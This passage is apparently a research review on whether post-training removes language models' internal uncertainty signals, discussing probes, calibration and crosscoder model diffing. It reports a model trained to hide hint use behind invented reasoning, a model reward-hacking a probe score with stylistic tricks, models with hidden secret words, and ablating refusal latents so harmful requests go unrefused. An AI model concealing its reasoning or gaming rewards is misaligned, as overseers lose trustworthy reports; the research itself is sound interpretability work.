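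Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the non-linear probe's 0.76 at high effort as a sign that the information was still present in a less linear form. Their other results don't consistently support this. When they predicted the model's success rate on competition problems, the rank correlation at high effort was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the non-linear one.

### A claim that reasoning models lose their uncertainty

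Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked whether post-training destroys the uncertainty information in hidden states or leaves it there unexpressed. They grouped reasoning models by whether their developers had used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT alone. For each model, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA trivia question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They conclude that the models trained with only one of the two methods had lost some of this information, while those trained with both had gained some.

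The paper's probe accuracies can't support this conclusion. The table compares them with the percentage of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly, which appears elsewhere in the paper.

| Reasoning model | Training | Probe, comparison model | TriviaQA, comparison model | Probe, reasoning model | TriviaQA, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
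| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5 | 54.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9 | 45.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 63.2 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the model's TriviaQA accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues entered the wrong figures in the May 2025 version of the paper. Nine exact matches would be very unlikely even if the probes always predicted "right", which would make their accuracy close to the model's. Yao and colleagues tested the probes on a random fifth of the 17,944 questions, where the model's accuracy would typically differ from its overall accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

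The figures would also be implausible as probe accuracies. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers only 15.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "wrong" would be right 84.5% of the time, far more often than a probe with 15.5% accuracy. For DeepMath-Zero, always predicting "wrong" would be right 65.6% of the time, compared with the reported 34.4%.

A separate problem with the Qwen3-32B comparison is that Yao and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so the difference can't be an effect of training.

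Their calibration results come from a different measurement and do not have this fault. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share matching the most common answer as the model's confidence. DeepMath-Zero's calibration error was 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than that of the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Error also rose by 0.015 and 0.073 in two SFT-only models, and fell by 0.026 in GLM-Z1-32B.

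DeepMath-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning without prior SFT, so its result isolates the effect of RLVR. But the same training lowered its TriviaQA accuracy by 20 points, and about 15% of its wrong responses repeated the same flawed reasoning. Its calibration error could have increased because accuracy fell and confidence did not fall as much. This increase doesn't show whether the hidden states still contain a better estimate of whether the answer will be correct.

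### Following difficulty through reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict problems' difficulty ratings, which stay fixed as the model changes. One set of ratings came from students' results on competition problems, and the other from language models' results on grade-school problems. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with a version of GRPO and fitted new probes to the checkpoint saved after each step. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%.

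The probes for student difficulty stayed as good or improved, but those for language-model difficulty got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%. The labels did not change, so the decline means these layers lost linearly decodable information about them.

But neither rating measures whether this particular model will solve a problem. As the model improves, other models' failures may predict its own less well, so it could lose information about them without becoming worse at judging its own answers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that training overwrites a noisy signal. They followed the probes through one training run of one small model, so it is unclear whether the same decline would happen in other runs or models.

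They also tested many finished models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and difficulty for students was 0.860 in the base model and 0.864 in the chat model. For programming contest problems, the correlation rose from 0.624 to 0.757 in the 8B model and from 0.649 to 0.811 in the 70B model. Post-training as a whole therefore did not remove information about difficulty. The prompts may explain part of the increase for programming, since the researchers used chat formatting for the base models too.

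### Correctness before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test comes from a Stanford student course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy took a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had already had SFT on the puzzle and gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a checker's reward (RLVR). Comparing the model before and after these steps isolates the effect of RLVR after SFT. Accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

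A linear probe at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.904 before reinforcement learning and 0.980 afterwards, when tested on 406 puzzles not used to train it. Right and wrong answers were balanced in training, and no puzzle had attempts in both the training and test data. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, and probes at random positions in the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.562 both before and after reinforcement learning. In a 1.5B model, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.974.

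A rise in AUROC calls for the same caution as a fall, because the target changed here too. Reinforcement learning may have made failures more obvious, for example through reasoning that either reaches a checked solution or plainly doesn't. The controls don't rule out that a text-only baseline would also have improved. Still, probes transferred between the two checkpoints with an AUROC of at least 0.95, so training appears to have kept much of the old representation.

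The small model often gave several answers in one response, and in 490 cases it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong last one. A probe at the start of each answer gave the first an average probability of 0.856 of being correct, and the last 0.154. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence against a hidden belief in the earlier answer. But the probe predicts whether the coming answer will be right, so an accurate probe should give a low score before a wrong answer. It doesn't test whether information about the earlier answer survived elsewhere. The result also means that the model gave last answers that the probe could already predict, from the hidden state, were probably wrong.

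Steering gave no evidence that the model used this signal. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state changed accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. Using the probe's score as the reward for further reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, because the model learned to produce stylistic features that raised the score without solving the puzzle.

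### Answers in the middle of long reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided such reasoning into pieces that each contained an answer, then trained probes on the final-layer hidden state at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was correct. On mathematics and logic problems, the probes' calibration error was usually below 0.1. Five of the six models had learned to reason through SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1. Only QwQ-32B had been through reinforcement learning, and the study had no earlier version of it for comparison.

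Low calibration error is weak evidence of a useful signal, because giving every answer the same probability can achieve it. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, is more informative. On logic problems, about 44% of the intermediate answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B were right. The probe's calibration error was 0.07, but its Brier score was 0.23, barely better than the roughly 0.25 produced by giving every answer a probability of 0.44. On the MATH problems the improvement was larger, with the probe scoring 0.14 and a constant guess about 0.18.

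Zhang and colleagues also compared this model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which the probe worked much less well. They suggest that SFT on long reasoning strengthens the information about correctness. But both models come from the same base model, which the researchers didn't probe, so they can't tell whether one kind of post-training added information or the other removed it. The reasoning model also writes out its checks, so its hidden states are computed from more relevant text than a short solution provides.

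The model did not make full use of the information the probe detected, and often kept reasoning after the probe could already predict that its answer was correct. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer passed 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens on MATH and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

### More information than the stated confidence

Probes have an unfair advantage over stated confidence in calibration because they are trained on labels for right and wrong answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a linear probe on TriviaQA at the point between Qwen3-14B's reasoning and its answer. To allow for the probe's advantage, it also fits a curve to TriviaQA results that converts the model's stated confidence into a calibrated probability. A third method predicts correctness from features such as the length of the reasoning, the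 number of hesitations and the stated confidence.

The table gives results on TriviaQA and average results on three other sets of factual questions. The last two rows show versions of Qwen3-14B trained to state the probe's estimate.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
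| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Surface features | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Linear probe | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.948 | 0.815 |
| Stated after training from the reasoning model | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.926 | 0.774 |
| Stated after training from the base model | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration removes the probe's advantage in calibration but can't remove its advantage in AUROC, because recalibration doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

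The paper describes Qwen3-14B as a product of reinforcement learning, but Yao and colleagues class it as an SFT-only model trained on a larger model's outputs. The gap therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, even setting aside the lack of a base model for comparison.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that predicts future events. When the model gave a forecast a probability of 0.93, the forecast was right only 70% of the time. Calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe.

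Other output-based confidence measures can perform much closer to a probe than a single stated number does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared six confidence signals after recalibrating them all. The linear probe had the best Brier score, 0.184, and the best output-based signal scored 0.187. A gap between a probe and the stated confidence may therefore come more from how the model puts its confidence into numbers than from information missing from its output as a whole.

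The probe on Qwen3-14B was also much better at identifying which questions the model would answer correctly than which of its answers to a given question were correct. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for separating them was only 0.650. The share of samples that gave the same answer did almost as well, at 0.637. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. In Countdown, however, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. This difference may arise because a model can check arithmetic within its response but usually can't check a half-remembered fact that way.

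Mistakes that the model makes consistently remain hard to detect. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.67, but only about 4% of the responses were right. The model's stated confidence was even more inflated, at 0.89.

### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

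If an accurate estimate exists inside a model, further training might teach the model to state it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses self-distillation to do this. Qwen3-14B answers each training question 20 times, giving a confidence figure each time. The probe scores the responses, and its score replaces every confidence figure in the text. Another model then filters out responses whose wording contradicts the new figure, and the researchers use 10,000 of the rest for supervised fine-tuning. The trained model states its confidence without the probe.

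Training that started from the reasoning model reduced calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.031, while training that started from the base model resulted in an error of 0.024. The improvement came from replacing the confidence figures in the training responses. A base model trained on responses with their original confidence figures still had a calibration error of 0.522 on the other question sets.

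The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the original model, with a reward for correct answers and accurate confidence. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They tuned these runs only lightly, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't work. Also, if almost all of a model's samples state similar confidence, there are few lower confidence values for the reward to reinforce.

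They then trained on the share of the 20 answers to each question that were right, instead of on the probe's score. This share is a more accurate estimate of how often the model answers correctly, but training on it gave worse calibration on the other question sets, with an error of 0.227 compared with 0.113 for the probe's score. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the hidden states, whereas the observed success rate also reflects factors the model would have to memorise question by question. This explanation assumes that the base model and the reasoning model represent the relevant information in similar ways. If they do, some of what the probe detects was available before post-training.

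In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, reinforcement learning made the model's stated confidence better calibrated. If the model states confidence p, the reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. Since 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)², this is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used, and it favours accurate confidence. Training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

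Training mainly changed the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence figure, and hardly changed those of the reasoning tokens. In the final layers, the logit lens showed high figures for both right and wrong answers before training, but low figures for many wrong answers afterwards. The geometry of the hidden states stayed nearly the same. These results are consistent with the model learning a new way to read out information it already had. However, the geometry measure compares hidden states as a whole, so it could miss a change along a single direction that matters for confidence.

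Applying a single temperature could not match this improvement. In a separate evaluation, it lowered calibration error from 0.357 to 0.185, while the trained model's error was 0.036. Training must have improved how confidence varied from answer to answer, as well as lowering confidence overall.

### What the text alone can predict

A probe may succeed by detecting features visible in the response itself, which wouldn't require the model to have an internal estimate of its own accuracy. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with Qwen3 reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its text-only baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, including how often the model checked or abandoned its work, where the final answer appeared and how long the sentences were.

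The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 for the baseline on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as evidence that a probe was using information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the predictions, so the hidden states seem to contain some extra information. The probe's advantage was much larger for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.858 for the surface features.

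A baseline matters even for probes applied before the model has written anything. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would answer mathematics problems correctly when it always chose its most likely next token. The length of the question was a better predictor (AUROC 0.73) than a linear probe (0.68).

Subhnil and colleagues also found that a probe can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors on particular kinds of failure. They sampled new continuations from different points in the 8B model's wrong responses to test whether the model could still have reached the right answer. In some responses, a single step had made success very unlikely from then on. The probe gave 81% of these wrong responses at least a 0.5 probability of being correct, compared with 47% of those from which the model could still have succeeded at every point tested.

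A second probe on the same hidden states ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The researchers trained it on how often the new continuations succeeded and also changed other parts of its design. The hidden states evidently contain several kinds of information related to success, and how a probe is trained affects which of them its score reflects.

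## Sparse dictionaries trained on base and chat models

Base and chat models seem to represent mostly the same concepts, and reinforcement learning seems to add few new ones. We would expect this if an internal uncertainty signal survived post-training. But the methods behind these findings can easily miss a change in confidence, and few researchers have used them to look for one.

A probe measures one property the researcher chose in advance. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find whatever training changed. Much of this work uses sparse dictionaries, which break hidden states into concepts without labels.

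### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

ĥ = Σ_j f_j d_j + b.

Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed direction d_j and an activation f_j. The autoencoder computes f_j from the hidden state, and f_j is zero on most tokens. The vector b is the same for every hidden state. Training brings the approximation ĥ as close as possible to the hidden state h while keeping the number of active latents small. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

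Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one concept. Researchers identify the concept by reading the text that activates the latent most. The approximation is never perfect, and the difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error.

### One dictionary for two models

Separate autoencoders for the base and chat models are hard to compare, because latent 500 in one has no connection to latent 500 in the other. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve this problem. It learns a single dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, set out how it works. Both models read the same text x, and each latent gets one activation that depends on both hidden states:

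f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base(x) + e_j^chat · h^chat(x) + c_j).

The vectors e_j and the number c_j are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each model then has its own decoder:

ĥ^base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b^base

ĥ^chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^chat + b^chat.

The original training loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty:

½‖h^base − ĥ^base‖ + ½‖h^chat − ĥ^chat‖ + μ Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖),

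where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This L1 penalty keeps most activations at zero.

The two models share each activation, so a latent can only express a difference between them through its two directions. If a concept matters only in the chat model, its base direction has nothing to contribute and should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

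Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)).

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. Suppose a latent's direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Then Δ = ½(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, so the latent is chat-only. On text where its activation is 3, it adds a vector of length 6 to the chat model's approximation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. If the base direction had length 1.8, Δ would be 0.55 and the latent would be shared. If it had length 1, Δ would be 0.75 and the latent would fall in none of the three categories.

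A latent can count as shared even if its vector is up to 25% longer in one model than in the other. The two vectors can also point in different directions, because the rule doesn't compare their directions.

### Concepts that only look new

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its finished chat version, using web text and conversations, so the comparison covers all of post-training. In the crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, 3,176 of the 73,728 latents were classified as chat-only, but most of them represented concepts that were also present in the base model.

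The penalty can produce this mistake in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, removing its base direction may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Training then shrinks the base direction to zero, and the concept becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the base model's approximation still includes the concept, but through other latents. Suppose one latent has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty, leaving out μ, is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 3, for a penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Both options give the same reconstruction, so their loss is equal and training does not favor the single shared latent.

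To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent's chat direction and found the multiple of it, β, that best fitted the base model's hidden states:

β^base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − h^base(x_i)‖².

They did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For example, if a concept is present at the same strength in both models, but on only 30% of the latent's active tokens in the base model and on all of them in the chat model, the ratio is 0.3. Repeating the test on the reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the approximations reveals decoupling.

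Their remedy was BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length. It multiplies each activation by the combined length of the latent's two directions, then keeps the activations with the n × k largest results across a batch of n inputs. Training no longer pushes a base direction to shrink when that direction helps the approximation. Splitting a concept between two latents now uses two of the n × k places instead of one.

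| Latents | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

BatchTopK labels far fewer latents as chat-only than the L1 crosscoder does, but it is better at finding real differences. It found 979 latents with ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1.

BatchTopK is also biased, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over a chat-specific latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they found more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled. The figure of 134 therefore depends on the method as well as the models.

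The shared latents also differ between the two models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of them had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with nearly the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text. The two models can evidently represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

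### Latents for false and missing information

Many of the 134 chat-only latents relate to an assistant's tasks, such as refusing requests, writing summaries or judging how long an answer should be. A few relate to knowledge. One activates when the user states something false, and another does the same but is more active on the markers between conversation turns. A third activates on requests that leave out necessary information.

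The latent most relevant to uncertainty responds to questions that need information the model can't access. Its activation reaches 52.4 on a question about the current price of gold and 46.4 on one about how the Giants played yesterday. It is zero on questions about what determines the gold price or who the Giants are.

This latent seems to detect a type of question. The examples don't show whether its activation rises gradually as facts become more obscure, or whether it predicts which of the model's answers will be wrong. Without that evidence, it is a poor candidate for a general measure of credence. But it suggests that post-training can strengthen a model's representation of missing knowledge, at least for some questions.

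However, post-training may not have created the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. A base model might already represent that a character in a story lacks some information, and the chat model might have learned to apply the same concept to itself.

### How much of the difference the latents explain

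To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's hidden state, added the chat directions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's output and the chat model's real output. The more a set of latents reduced the divergence, the more of the difference between the models it explained.

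Using the whole dictionary closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses, and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the models differ most. Of the 3,176 latents ranked highest by Δ, the upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half only 6%, so Δ identifies latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour.

Over full responses, replacing the base model's reconstruction error (the part of the hidden state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct) with the chat model's closed slightly more of the gap than using all the latents did. Early in the response, it closed much less of the gap than the latents did. The dictionary therefore describes how a chat model begins an answer better than how it continues one. This seriously limits its use for studying confidence in reasoning models, which give their final answer after a long chain of reasoning.

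KL divergence also reflects every difference in next-token probabilities, including those due to tone and formatting. Even a set of latents that eliminated the divergence would not show which of them raised the model's confidence.

### Base-model dictionaries applied to chat models

Before crosscoders, researchers used a simpler method to test whether fine-tuning changes a model's concepts. They applied a base model's autoencoder to its chat version. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the hidden states at one layer of Mistral-7B's chat version with approximations from an autoencoder trained on the base model. The chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with an autoencoder trained on its own hidden states. The method also worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but it failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base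 and chat weights were unusually different. In all three models, it failed on a group of hidden states with very large norms, less than 1% of the total, which the researchers excluded from most of their analysis.

Kissane and colleagues took this as evidence that the hidden states of base and chat models are often very similar. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) showed that similarity is only part of the explanation. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from pretraining text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text.

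The base and chat hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base autoencoder still approximated the chat model's hidden states on these tokens fairly well, but many of the active latents differed from those active for the base model. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model had 100 active latents, so the models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

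Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing concepts become active. Some of the turnover may be less meaningful, because a large dictionary can contain several latents for closely related concepts, and a small change in the hidden state can switch which of them is active.

They tested their explanation on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose 64 latents from the base model's dictionary, those whose activations in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. A combination of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the combination from the chat model's hidden states reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the refusal direction itself had the same effect. Latents chosen by their activations in the base model were much less effective, and only five of them were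 among the 64 chosen using the chat model.

A model can therefore keep a concept through post-training but use it completely differently. In the case of uncertainty, a chat model might keep the base model's latent for doubtful claims but activate it on fewer of the questions it is likely to get wrong. The dictionary would still fit even though the model's internal estimates had changed.

### Small changes with large effects

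A crosscoder is trained to minimise total reconstruction error, so it is more likely to learn concepts that are common and strongly represented. Suppose a shared concept contributes a vector of length 3 to both models' hidden states on one token in ten. Leaving it out adds an average squared error of 0.1 × 9 × 2 = 1.8 per token. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 2 to one model on one token in a thousand, leaving that out adds only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. Learning the shared concept therefore reduces the error 450 times as much, even if the rare change determines how the model behaves.

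Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, identify this as the reason that standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(h^ft − h^base) − (W^ft − W^base) z‖²,

where h^ft is the fine-tuned model's hidden state, z is the list of activations and each W is a decoder matrix. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and exclude them from this loss, so the other 80% have to account for the difference. Part of the training text consists of answers that either the base model or the fine-tuned model wrote to general prompts, and both models read each answer. This makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent without requiring the researcher to know what those effects are.

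The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have a particular quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word that the model hints at but won't reveal. In each model, they found latents that strengthened or weakened the quirk when used for steering. Standard crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects, although both kinds of crosscoder explained a similar share of the variance. A crosscoder with good overall reconstruction can therefore still miss the important change.

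These quirks may be easier to find than a change in confidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states in a recognisable way, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift. According to the paper, narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models, whose training data is much more varied.

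### Dictionaries before and after reinforcement learning

Comparisons between Gemma's base and chat models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues also compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and Nvidia had trained the second further with prolonged reinforcement learning. With the L1 crosscoder, they found 59 latents that seemed specific to the later model, but 58 failed the ratio test. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found none, so that method detected no concept added by reinforcement learning after SFT. However, BatchTopK favors shared latents, so it could easily miss a small change.

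Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) directly compared SFT and reinforcement learning in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained one copy of each base model, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems. They then trained crosscoders on each pair of models and on all three versions together. Most latents were shared. SFT produced many latents nearly exclusive to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced very few.

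These crosscoders use the L1 penalty that misled earlier researchers, so the number of new latents is unreliable. The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning is more believable, because the same penalty was used for both and the result agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. But the L1 penalty is most likely to mislabel concepts as new when their strength has changed, so part of the contrast could reflect how much SFT strengthened existing concepts.

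Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders on checkpoints from each run and compared the 50 most model-specific latents. After SFT, these stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next, but during reinforcement learning almost all of them changed between checkpoints until near the end. The researchers interpret this as continual reorganisation. However, if hardly any latents are specific to the trained model, tiny differences between crosscoders could reorder the top 50.

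They next identified latents that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on questions that only this model answered correctly. Setting these latents to a high value in the base model made it answer between 12.5% and 55.6% of such questions correctly. But the base model had originally got all of them wrong, so changing its answers could not lower its score. On a question with four options, switching at random to one of the other three would be correct a third of the time, and five of the ten reported gains are no larger than that.

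In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on hidden states pooled from a model and all its checkpoints, so that every latent has the same direction throughout training. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics with GRPO, so the study shows what reinforcement learning adds to a chat model. They measured how much each latent's average activation changed between the start and end of training.

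Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The latents that became more active mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Steering the starting model with these latents raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, similar to the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, though much longer training raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%.

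These formatting changes could affect measurements of confidence. If reinforcement learning makes step breaks and answer markers more predictable, a confidence score averaged over every token will rise, even if the model's estimate of its own correctness stays the same.

The averages could also hide a change in uncertainty. Suppose a latent for confidence has an activation of 2 on easy problems and 0 on hard ones before training, and 1 on both afterwards. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the average is 1 before and after. Du, Tang and colleagues would record no change, even though the latent's activation no longer depends on whether a problem is easy or hard.

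In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar measured how easily other effects of reinforcement learning can obscure the effect being studied. They used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B IT to follow hints in multiple-choice prompts while inventing reasoning that never mentioned them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without. They then applied sparse dictionaries trained on the original model to the new one. These dictionaries, called cross-layer transcoders, approximate the network's feed-forward computations. Where they fitted the new model badly, GRPO had presumably added new computation.

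The fit was worst at layers 20 to 23, and two latents were active on every tested prompt in the new model but on none in the original. But the hint-specific part of the change was only about a tenth of the total, and the method could not separate it from harmless changes in format. Singhal and Kumar found that the change was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They conclude that the model had learned a general mechanism for concealment, though a change in format affecting both kinds of prompt would produce the same correlation.

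Dictionaries can sometimes isolate a specific effect of reinforcement learning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's new use of tools to one latent. Confidence may not have a comparable latent, because it varies by degrees and affects almost every answer, whereas tool use is either present in a response or absent.

### Looking for confidence in a dictionary

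*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that confidence is spread across many latents. In an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a base model, it found that 307 of 24,576 latents correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct. The autoencoder covered layer 6, whereas probes for correctness worked best at layer 11, so a later layer might represent confidence with fewer latents. But if hundreds of latents each carry a little of the signal, post-training could alter it through many small changes that would look unimportant individually.

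A latent that correlates with correctness might also track something else, such as the spread of the model's output probabilities. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) proposes separating the two by sorting multiple-choice answers by whether they are right and whether output entropy is high or low, leaving out the middle half of the entropy range. Latents that differ between confident and uncertain answers, but not between right and wrong ones, count as pure uncertainty latents. Applying the same test before and after reinforcement learning could show whether the latents that track correctness weaken while those that track output confidence strengthen.

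Even if a crosscoder finds a confidence latent, its results could be misleading about whether training changed that latent. The temperature of 2.5 that repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model would be consistent with an internal signal that had grown 2.5 times. The latent's chat direction would then be 2.5 times as long as its base direction, so Δ would be ½(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.8, which falls between the ranges for shared and chat-only latents. About 15% of the latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma fell outside the three categories, and researchers usually leave them unexamined because they focus on chat-only latents.

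A uniform shift would be even harder to see. If post-training added the same amount of confidence to every hidden state, the crosscoder could account for it by changing only the constant vector b^chat. Every latent could keep its old activation and directions, so the dictionary would look unchanged even though the internal signal had become overconfident everywhere. A researcher who had already found a confidence direction with a probe could detect the shift by comparing b^chat with b^base along that direction.

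## Training experiments that reward claims regardless of the evidence

Some experiments reward a model for making a claim whether or not the evidence supports it. If the model's internal signal of what is true remains after this training, researchers should still be able to find the truth in its hidden states when it asserts something else. The experiments that examined hidden states mostly found this, but in most of them the training still gave the model some incentive to track the truth.

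### A shopping assistant trained to please

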